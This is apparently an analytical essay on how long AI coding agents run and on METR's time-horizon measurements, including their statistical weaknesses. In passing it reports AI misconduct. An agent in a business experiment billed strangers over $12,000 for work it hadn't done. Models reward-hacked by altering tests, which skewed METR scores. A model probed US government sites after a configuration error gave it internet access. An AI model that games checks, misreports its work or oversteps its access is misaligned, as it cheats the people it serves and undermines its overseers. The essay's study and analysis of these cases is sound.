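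When the last theorem was proved on 17 August, the platform had checked each of about 30,000 pieces separately. Anthropic then rechecked the 29,511 theorems that the proof needs, and two other checking programs confirmed the result. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus short proof of the theorem appear valid. Buzzard looked for signs that the agents had exploited such a bug, found none and thought it extremely unlikely that they had.

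The Next Web estimates that the output would have cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. That estimate leaves out input, which made up more than 99% of the tokens in the Bun port, so outside customers might have paid considerably more.

### Why the records make a poor trend

The longest reported run grew from seven hours in May 2025 to more than three weeks in January 2026, a 72-fold increase, or one doubling every 1.3 months. The later runs in the table are all shorter, at two weeks, 16 days and 11 days. The table therefore shows either rapid growth or a decline, depending on the end date, but the shorter run for the Fermat proof isn't evidence that agents have got worse since January.

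Developers also choose which runs to announce, and the longest of many runs is weak evidence about the rest. Suppose one run in 1,000 lasts more than ten hours and one in 10,000 lasts more than 100. A developer can then expect one run of more than ten hours in the first 1,000, and one of more than 100 hours by the time users have started 10,000. Its record rises about tenfold because people used the model more, even though the model hasn't changed.

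Reported run lengths tend to leave out failed attempts. Several attempts before the 11-day Fermat run broke down because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic disclosed these failures and credits the later success to the switch to Prove2Me. The failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, but the 11 days do not include their running time.

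The Bun port might also have gone unreported. Six days in, with 99.8% of tests passing, Sumner saw "a very high chance" that he would throw the code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. Companies do sometimes publish failures. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, but the attempt also produced a new result on a related question. Cursor's comparison of many runs comes closest to a fair sample. It found that users merged code from long-running agents about as often as code from other agents.

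Parallel agents increase the total amount of work, and waiting increases the elapsed time. Sixty-four agents working for 11 days would put in almost two years of agent time, but the longest single session in the Bun port could have been a few hours or less. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had 72 hours and $300 each, and were told to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them were idle for most of the time, one for over 40 hours without a break. Holloran's *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026) describes a computer that started a session five times a day and left the results for him to review, so no single run lasted the full five months.

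Bottleneck Labs' experiment also had a more open-ended goal than the record runs. The agents had no test suite for checking whether a business plan was sound. They earned nothing, and one billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done. One experiment can't show that agents fail at all open-ended work, but this one fits the pattern in the table, where every run with a known method of checking had written requirements, a plan or a precise target.

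### Endurance and difficulty

METR's results show that running time and task difficulty can diverge widely. Opus 4 reportedly ran for over seven hours, but its 50% time horizon on METR's tests was only 80 minutes. When Anthropic announced 30 hours for Sonnet 4.5, tdko predicted that METR would find nothing close to that, and METR's estimate was 1 hour 53 minutes. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the reported running time rose more than fourfold, while the time horizon rose by about 40%.

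The figures are compatible, because a 50% horizon requires success in half of all attempts, while an announcement needs only one success. Suppose Opus 4's long run had been a task that takes a human seven hours. A model with an 80-minute horizon would complete it about 2.6% of the time under Ord's constant-hazard formula, and about 15% of the time under the Weibull curve with the shape parameter typical of AI models. Under either formula, a company with many runs could find a success.

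A long run may also consist of easier work than its duration suggests, since an agent can fix a hundred small faults one after another or repeat failed attempts. The harness affects the length of a run too. One of Cursor's customers gave the same bug to the same model in two harnesses. The ordinary agent fixed it fairly quickly, while the long-running one went on to look for similar faults and write more tests. The second run may have been more useful, but it was longer because of the harness, not because the assignment was harder.

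OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* nevertheless introduces long agent runs with METR's chart, which makes it easy to confuse how long an agent runs with how long the task would take a person, which is what METR measures. In the largest projects, the agents' run is shorter than the human time. Sumner estimates that the Bun port, which took 11 days, would have taken three engineers about a year. That year wouldn't be comparable to a METR horizon either, because much of the port consisted of files that agents could translate side by side. Compiling the Linux kernel was closer to METR's idea of a long task, and the 16 agents stalled on it until Carlini found a way to divide the work.

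## How long agents run in everyday use

Runs that last for days are rare. Anthropic found in its February 2026 autonomy study that half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds. The study includes turns that Anthropic would never announce, so it reflects ordinary use much better than record-length runs do.

### Turn length in Claude Code

A turn ended when Claude finished or asked a question, or when the user interrupted it. The median turn length stayed between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

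The short median probably reflects short requests more than any limit on the agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, reports that only 60.3% of turns in one week of June 2026 used a tool. In the rest, the model just replied with text.

An increase from 25 to 45 minutes is a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 doublings. The rise took between 3 and 3.4 months, depending on the exact dates, so the doubling time is

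d = t / log₂(45/25) = 3.5 to 4 months.

This increase is less than one doubling, and a straight line fits two points as well as an exponential curve does. A year after the January peak, the 99.9th percentile would be almost seven hours if growth were exponential, but two hours if it rose by the same number of minutes every month.

The doubling time also depends on the end date. Anthropic's comparison with METR's results gives the 99.9th percentile as about 42 minutes. If that was the value in mid-February, the doubling time since late September was about six months. The percentile didn't grow between early January and mid-February.

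The mix of users is a bigger difficulty in interpreting the 99.9th percentile than random error, because even a million turns leave 1,000 above that level. Suppose one in 100 turns by experienced users lasts more than 30 minutes and one in 200 lasts more than 45, while new users have no turns that long. The 99.9th percentile is then 30 minutes if experienced users account for 10% of all turns, and 45 minutes if they account for 20%. The figure could rise by half without anyone leaving the agent alone for longer, and fall again when new users arrive.

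Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic suggests as one reason for the decline. It also suggests that people went back to work after the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined tasks. If so, holiday projects probably also helped produce the January peak. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* describes a dip, then a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

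Anthropic argues that if better models alone had lengthened the turns, the percentile would have jumped with each release. It rose smoothly instead, so the company also credits growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. The smooth rise is reasonable evidence that capability was not the only cause. It is weaker evidence of how much capability contributed, because a jump would look gradual anyway on a chart that shows a seven-day average, when users take time to switch models and find out what a new one can do.

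### Other records of turn length

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from spring 2026. The median run lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was eight minutes, the 99th was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. Jellyfish records run times in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's figure of 45 minutes in January and Jellyfish's 94 minutes in the spring aren't comparable, so they don't show that run length doubled again in about three months. Jellyfish counts time when the agent is inactive, and its data come from a different group of users. One of the long runs lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In another, the agent just checked something every ten minutes and produced no output.

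Jellyfish also compared two models. The 99.9th percentile stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6. With the newer Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and then settled near 90. Jellyfish concludes that the new model can run for longer, but 90 minutes is within the older model's range. The peak may have come from enthusiasts who gave the new model their most ambitious projects first.

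The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes) each, about 20 times the average for the shortest 90%. But they also lasted at least 94 minutes, while a typical turn took about one, so they probably produced fewer commits per minute.

Some turns are long because tools fail. In an analysis of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, summarised by Vaughan (2026) in *87% Agent, 13% Human*, tools failed in 9% of turns. Those turns averaged 36 calls to the model, four times the session median. Failed commands can also take much longer than successful ones. More reliable tools would shorten these turns and improve the agent.

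The most recent figure comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code and the rest from other agents. The 99.9th percentile of agent running time was almost an hour.

| | Anthropic | Jellyfish Research | Baumann and colleagues |
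|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to February 2026 | Spring 2026 | Eight months to September 2026 |
| Users | All interactive users of Claude Code | Companies using Claude Code | Open-source programmers who opted in |
| 99.9th percentile | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45, then falling | 94 minutes | Almost an hour |

All three figures for the longest one in 1,000 turns are between 25 minutes and an hour and a half. In chronological order, they rise steeply and then fall, but they don't form a time series, and differences in users and definitions could account for both changes.

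Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 but counts actions instead of minutes. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. Baumann and colleagues' totals work out to a similar figure, nearly nine tool calls per prompt.

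The number of actions depended heavily on the user. Novices' prompts typically led to five actions and experts' to 12, and the difference remained when Anthropic compared similar tasks, occupations and models. Over the seven months, the estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%, but the study doesn't show whether the more valuable work took longer per turn. It also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which may well include many of the longest runs.

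OpenAI's figures on running time show rapid growth, but they measure each person's total agent hours per day rather than the length of a single turn. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary of the Codex study, reports that OpenAI's staff had a median of 2.5 hours of agent work per day in June 2026. The 99th percentile was 71 hours, up 88% since April, which would mean a doubling time of just over two months. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* confirms that the heaviest users spread their hours over multiple agents, so the total could have grown without any single turn getting longer.

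The same study contains better evidence that users became more ambitious. It found that the share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026, from a low base. A classifier estimated the hours, and the figure counts requests whether or not the agent completed them.

### Who ends a turn

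Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

These changes are consistent with users moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. More auto-approval therefore does not necessarily mean less supervision. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

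Some of the difference in auto-approval between new and experienced users may come from who keeps using the agent. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study in mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have been more trusting from the start. To find out whether experience changes behaviour, Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time.

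Approval is also a poor measure of attention. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that many people had been clicking "yes" without much thought. It also describes Claude Code's newer Auto Mode, which monitors commands and requires human approval only for those it considers too dangerous. Auto Mode removes many clicks, so approval rates from before and after its introduction measure different things.

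The agent can end a turn itself by asking a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 12% it lacked a password or other access. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

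Baumann and colleagues found instead that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification, while users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on the agent's work in another 45.7%, mainly by correcting it or reporting failures. Most of their users were experienced enough to give detailed criticism, and the data include agents from companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic itself warns that its agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that never asks questions will have longer turns than one that asks when it should, so a longer turn can be a sign of worse judgement.

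New features make it even harder to say where a turn ends. With Anthropic's `/goal` command, one turn can follow another without a new prompt. Ten 20-minute turns could then add up to more than three hours of unattended work, while the recorded turn length would still be 20 minutes. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) also warns that when one agent starts another, the messages it writes can look exactly like human ones in logs. An analyst could then split one long unattended run into many short turns.

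Anthropic's records of its own staff avoid the problem of a rapidly growing customer base. Interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 while success on the hardest tasks doubled, so staff probably hadn't just stopped paying attention. But Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of these sessions, and Anthropic didn't give the success rates, so the increase could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The number of interventions per session would also fall if staff split their work into shorter sessions.

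### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites the smooth rise in turn length, the results from its own staff, and the gap between METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and the much shorter turns in Claude Code. If Anthropic is right, agents could run much longer in 2027 even if models stopped improving, because users could give them more autonomy.

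The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the argument, because METR's figure of 4 hours 49 minutes is how long the task would take a human. An agent working seven times as fast would finish it in 41 minutes, and the longest turns in Claude Code are already about that long. Anthropic warns about the comparison but still treats the two figures together as a sign that the use of agents lags behind their ability.

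A 50% chance of success is also too low for much real work. METR estimated that the same model had an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a human 27 minutes. A programmer who has to clean up after each failure may be right to check in often, even if the agent could sometimes finish a much larger job alone.

The logs collected by Baumann and colleagues support this more cautious view. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote made it into users' commits. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Programmers chose which sessions to run this way, so harder or less carefully run projects may explain part of the gap. Even so, users pushed back on almost half of all turns, which suggests that the agents would have done worse without them. At OpenAI, more than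 half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

There is still some evidence for the overhang. Experts get far more work out of each prompt than novices using the same models, which suggests that many users could delegate more if they learned to give better instructions. That is a narrower claim than Anthropic's, because it depends on the user's skill and not only on trust. The staff results also suggest an overhang, but the models improved over the months they cover, so they can't show that the older models could have done more. A direct test would randomly assign users to approve every action or none, keep the model and tasks the same, and compare the finished work.

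### When the developer stops the work

Developers have also limited unattended work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control, then restored limited access.

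After a security incident that month, OpenAI imposed a wider restriction. It stopped its most advanced models from doing work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It later allowed some of this work again under tighter controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

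OpenAI's new controls can cut a run short. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could run unattended for days if nothing looked wrong, but should have to stop within about an hour of a serious concern. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

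In September, OpenAI again paused training and internal use of its most capable models, after one had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to pause again. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had barred the models from accessing the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

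Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has since announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released new models and Anthropic said it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. This delay doesn't limit how long current agents can run.

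OpenAI's pauses applied to its own research, so they would have little effect on customers' sessions with released models. They may have lowered the company's internal figures for agent use during those weeks. The pauses also mean that a more capable model can temporarily run unattended for less time than its predecessor, because the developer trusts it less.

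## The length of task that models can complete

How long an agent runs is a poor measure of how hard a task it can finish. The most widely used measure of difficulty is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, it rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. By then the best models were passing so many of METR's tasks that METR could no longer tell how far their time horizons exceeded 16 hours. In November it introduced longer tasks.

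### From test runs to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). According to METR's March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection named HCAST, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems in AI research. METR has measured or estimated how long each task takes a human.

METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in the main suite several times, with a limit on tokens and time. METR's website gives six runs per task, while the March analysis gives eight as typical. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. People review any runs that look like cheating, and METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least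 one to two weeks.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80%, this is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

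Suppose an agent attempts four tasks eight times each. The fit looks for the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable, which here are 32 minutes and 0.9:

| Task length | Successes in 8 runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 7 (88%) | 87% |
| 16 min | 5 (63%) | 65% |
| 64 min | 3 (38%) | 35% |
| 256 min | 1 (13%) | 13% |

The agent's 50% horizon is therefore 32 minutes, although none of the tasks is that long. Its 80% horizon is 32 × (1/4)^(1/0.9), or about seven minutes.

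METR's own fit also accounts for similarity between tasks. The 228 tasks belong to about 80 families, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times. To get a confidence interval, METR draws many random samples of the families, tasks and runs, and repeats the fit on each.

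The method works because the time a task takes a human strongly, though far from perfectly, predicts whether a model will succeed, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon on METR's first suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, in the middle of that range. A user who gives GPT-5 a two-hour job may therefore not have an even chance of success on each attempt, because on many such jobs it will fail however often it tries.

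METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many users would need that reliability. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human completion times are harder to get. A few broken tasks could also distort the result.

### Published levels

The table gives 50% horizons on METR's first suite (TH1) and on TH1.1. The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 update.

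| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Interval on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | 58–170 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 11 h 59 min | 5.3–66 h |
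| Claude Mythos Preview | — | At least 16 h | — |

The first two columns of figures show how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to cheat on. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by 35%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

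METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, the switch raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the one for o3 from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the differences between the two suites to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. It has also revised some older figures slightly, so the 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 differs from the 113 minutes it first published.

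The January figures also predate a correction made on 3 March 2026. Until then, METR's calculation included a penalty that made every fitted curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerates the horizon. METR says that removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 could drop to as little as 256.

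The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already includes the correction. It was twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out only two months earlier (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the model's figure is best read as a minimum. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the result as success on "some tasks" of roughly 16 hours. That is a weaker claim than a 50% horizon, since even a model with a much shorter horizon completes some long tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the same model a horizon of four hours at 80% reliability.

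These figures don't cover all of the best models. METR has limited staff, and its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could show the limit of its ability.

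Suppose a stronger agent passes 8, 8, 7 and 6 of its eight runs on the same four tasks as in the small example above. Its fitted 50% horizon is about ten hours, although the longest task takes a human little more than four. With one more success on that task, the horizon would be 35 hours. The fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the data, so a small change in its slope moves the crossing point a long way.

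METR has much more data than this, but still few long tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite, and none longer than 30 hours. The extra tasks helped narrow the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR had attributed the original upper limit of more than 20 hours to noise. The interval widened again for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate, and David Rein of METR told readers to take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally.

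METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, and concludes that METR must build much longer tasks. This is expensive because if three professionals each complete a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of work to measure how long that one task takes humans, plus the hours of anyone who tries and fails.

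### Human times that nobody measured

METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. It later compared both measured and estimated times with the best available evidence and found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily take four hours.

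Averaging several attempts gives a more accurate task length. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of three attempts should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true length in 80% of cases. A researcher's estimate doesn't get this benefit.

Random errors in METR's estimates of task length don't cancel out among the longest tasks. The tasks with the highest recorded lengths include a disproportionate number that METR has overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include many who were lucky. A model that solves one of these tasks gets credit for a longer task than it completed. METR therefore thinks that its estimates of the best models' horizons are probably too high.

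It tried two ways of finding out by how much. The simpler one treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowers recent models' horizons by 10–15%. In the other, METR deliberately added more random error to the task lengths and measured how the horizon changed. It assumed the relationship

H(λ) = H(0) × e^(bλ),

where H(0) is the published horizon and λ is the amount of added noise. At λ = 1, the data contain twice as much noise as before, and at λ = −1 they would contain none. METR can only test positive values, so it has to extend the curve backwards. This suggests that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

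Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only successful times, so a programmer who gives up after six hours doesn't affect its estimate of the task's length, even though the failure suggests the task is harder than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler found that counting such failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. This adjustment is about as large as METR's noise correction, so it isn't clear that the published horizons are too high overall. Including the uncertainty in the human times also made the confidence intervals 14% wider.

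### Choices in the analysis

Some uncertainty would remain even if METR knew exactly how long each task takes humans. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models occasionally do. Because a flatter curve makes those failures less improbable, they flatten the fit, which lowers the 80% horizon and, for the best models, raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

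METR also tried curves that allow for occasional careless failures, curves of other shapes and methods that assume no particular shape. The estimates of Opus 4.6's time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and two at 80%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the success of this method suggests that some of the differences between models in that ratio are noise.

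A few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks makes little difference to most models' results, but it lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 had never completed. This could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the task in training. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. METR therefore treats the high scores as legitimate.

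| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Longest tasks capped at 8 hours | About 10–11 h |
| Estimated noise in task lengths removed | About 8 h, possibly 5–12 h |

The last two rows apply METR's percentages for leading models to Opus 4.6. Every result is within or close to the lower end of the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Eight to ten hours would be as defensible a summary of these tests as 12, and would still put Opus 4.6 well above GPT-5.

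Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the more basic assumption in METR's formula that doubling a task's length always reduces the odds of success by the same proportion, whether the task grows from three minutes to six or from five hours to ten. He re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption, using item-response theory, a method from exam scoring that infers how hard a question is from who answers it correctly.

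The difficulty of a task for AI barely changed between two and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost in line with METR's assumption. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise from GPT-4's horizon of a few minutes to about half an hour less impressive than it looks, but not the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which started at an hour.

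### Runs in which the model cheated

METR scores its tasks with scripts, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. In the subscription example, an agent could change the failing test so that it always passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

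Cheating on long tasks can raise a model's measured horizon at one success rate and lower it at another. In the first worked example, the agent passed one of its eight runs on the 256-minute task. Suppose it cheats in three of the other seven and the script counts those as successes. Those three runs, out of 32 in total, raise its 50% horizon from 32 minutes to 84. Its 80% horizon falls from about seven minutes to three and a half, because the better results on the longest task make the whole curve flatter.

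METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its estimate of the model's 50% horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1, so it also depends on extending the curve far beyond the tasks in that suite. The lower figure would put the model slightly below Claude Opus 4.6. METR did not consider either figure robust.

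It is reasonable to count a run in which the agent cheats as a failure, because the agent hasn't shown that it can do the task. But it might have succeeded honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Leaving out the run avoids assuming either success or failure, but may remove mostly hard tasks, since a model is probably more likely to take a shortcut when it can't find a solution. For measuring autonomy, counting cheating as failure makes the most sense, because someone who asks an agent to fix a bug still has the bug if the agent alters the test instead.

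The choice of scoring rule also affects comparisons between developers. If one developer's models cheat more often than another's, a strict rule that counts cheating as failure lowers their horizons more, so the gap between the two partly reflects how often their models cheat. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would reduce this problem but wouldn't settle which rule is right.

### The update of November 2026

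METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models' abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, using a new set of tasks called TH2. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

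Press reports put the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, it is 2.5 times the task length at which TH1.1 stopped giving reliable results, and more than three times METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. But the figures may not be comparable, because the two suites contain different tasks, and a much smaller change of suite changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

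Naam reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that gives a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Todd estimated this indirectly, from Anthropic's internal capability index instead of METR's long tasks. Such estimates are possible because a model's score on a broad capability index has roughly predicted its horizon. On the research group Epoch's index, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the relationship is based on models whose horizons METR could measure on its older tasks, and it may not hold for stronger ones.

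Longer tasks address the first weakness of TH1.1 because they again give METR tasks that the best models fail. But they make the second weakness worse if METR has to estimate how long the tasks would take people. If the estimates share an error, adding more tasks doesn't average it out.

Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that check whether tasks that take people longer are still harder for AI, especially when a suite gains longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include one appendix of time-horizon diagnostics and another on how they estimated difficulty. These checks matter more for a figure like Astra's than they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about one hour, because METR had timed people on many tasks of that length.

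### Tests of judgment

These horizons come mainly from tasks with a clear description and a result that a script can check. In November METR also tested models on work that depends more on judgment. According to Newsroom America, one assignment was to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another assignment, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

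The first test is close to METR's own work, so its staff should be able to recognise a good design. But people also find it hard to invent useful evaluations, so a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by human researchers the same staff would find useful. Ideally, the staff would judge those designs without knowing who wrote them. The philosophy test is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison. However, people often disagree about how good a philosophical argument is, so a low score may partly mean that a model has different standards from the people who set the reference scores.

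Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If the bar is a minimum standard, the higher rating could be consistent with the finding that no design was useful. For example, a design might be coherent and technically sound but still measure something METR doesn't need to know.

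Training is a likely reason for the gap between these results and the long horizons. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In programming and mathematics, a test suite or a proof checker can do this thousands of times an hour, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was worth pursuing. The agent also lacks quick feedback while it works. If it designs an evaluation around a bad idea, no test fails, so it can finish the design without noticing.

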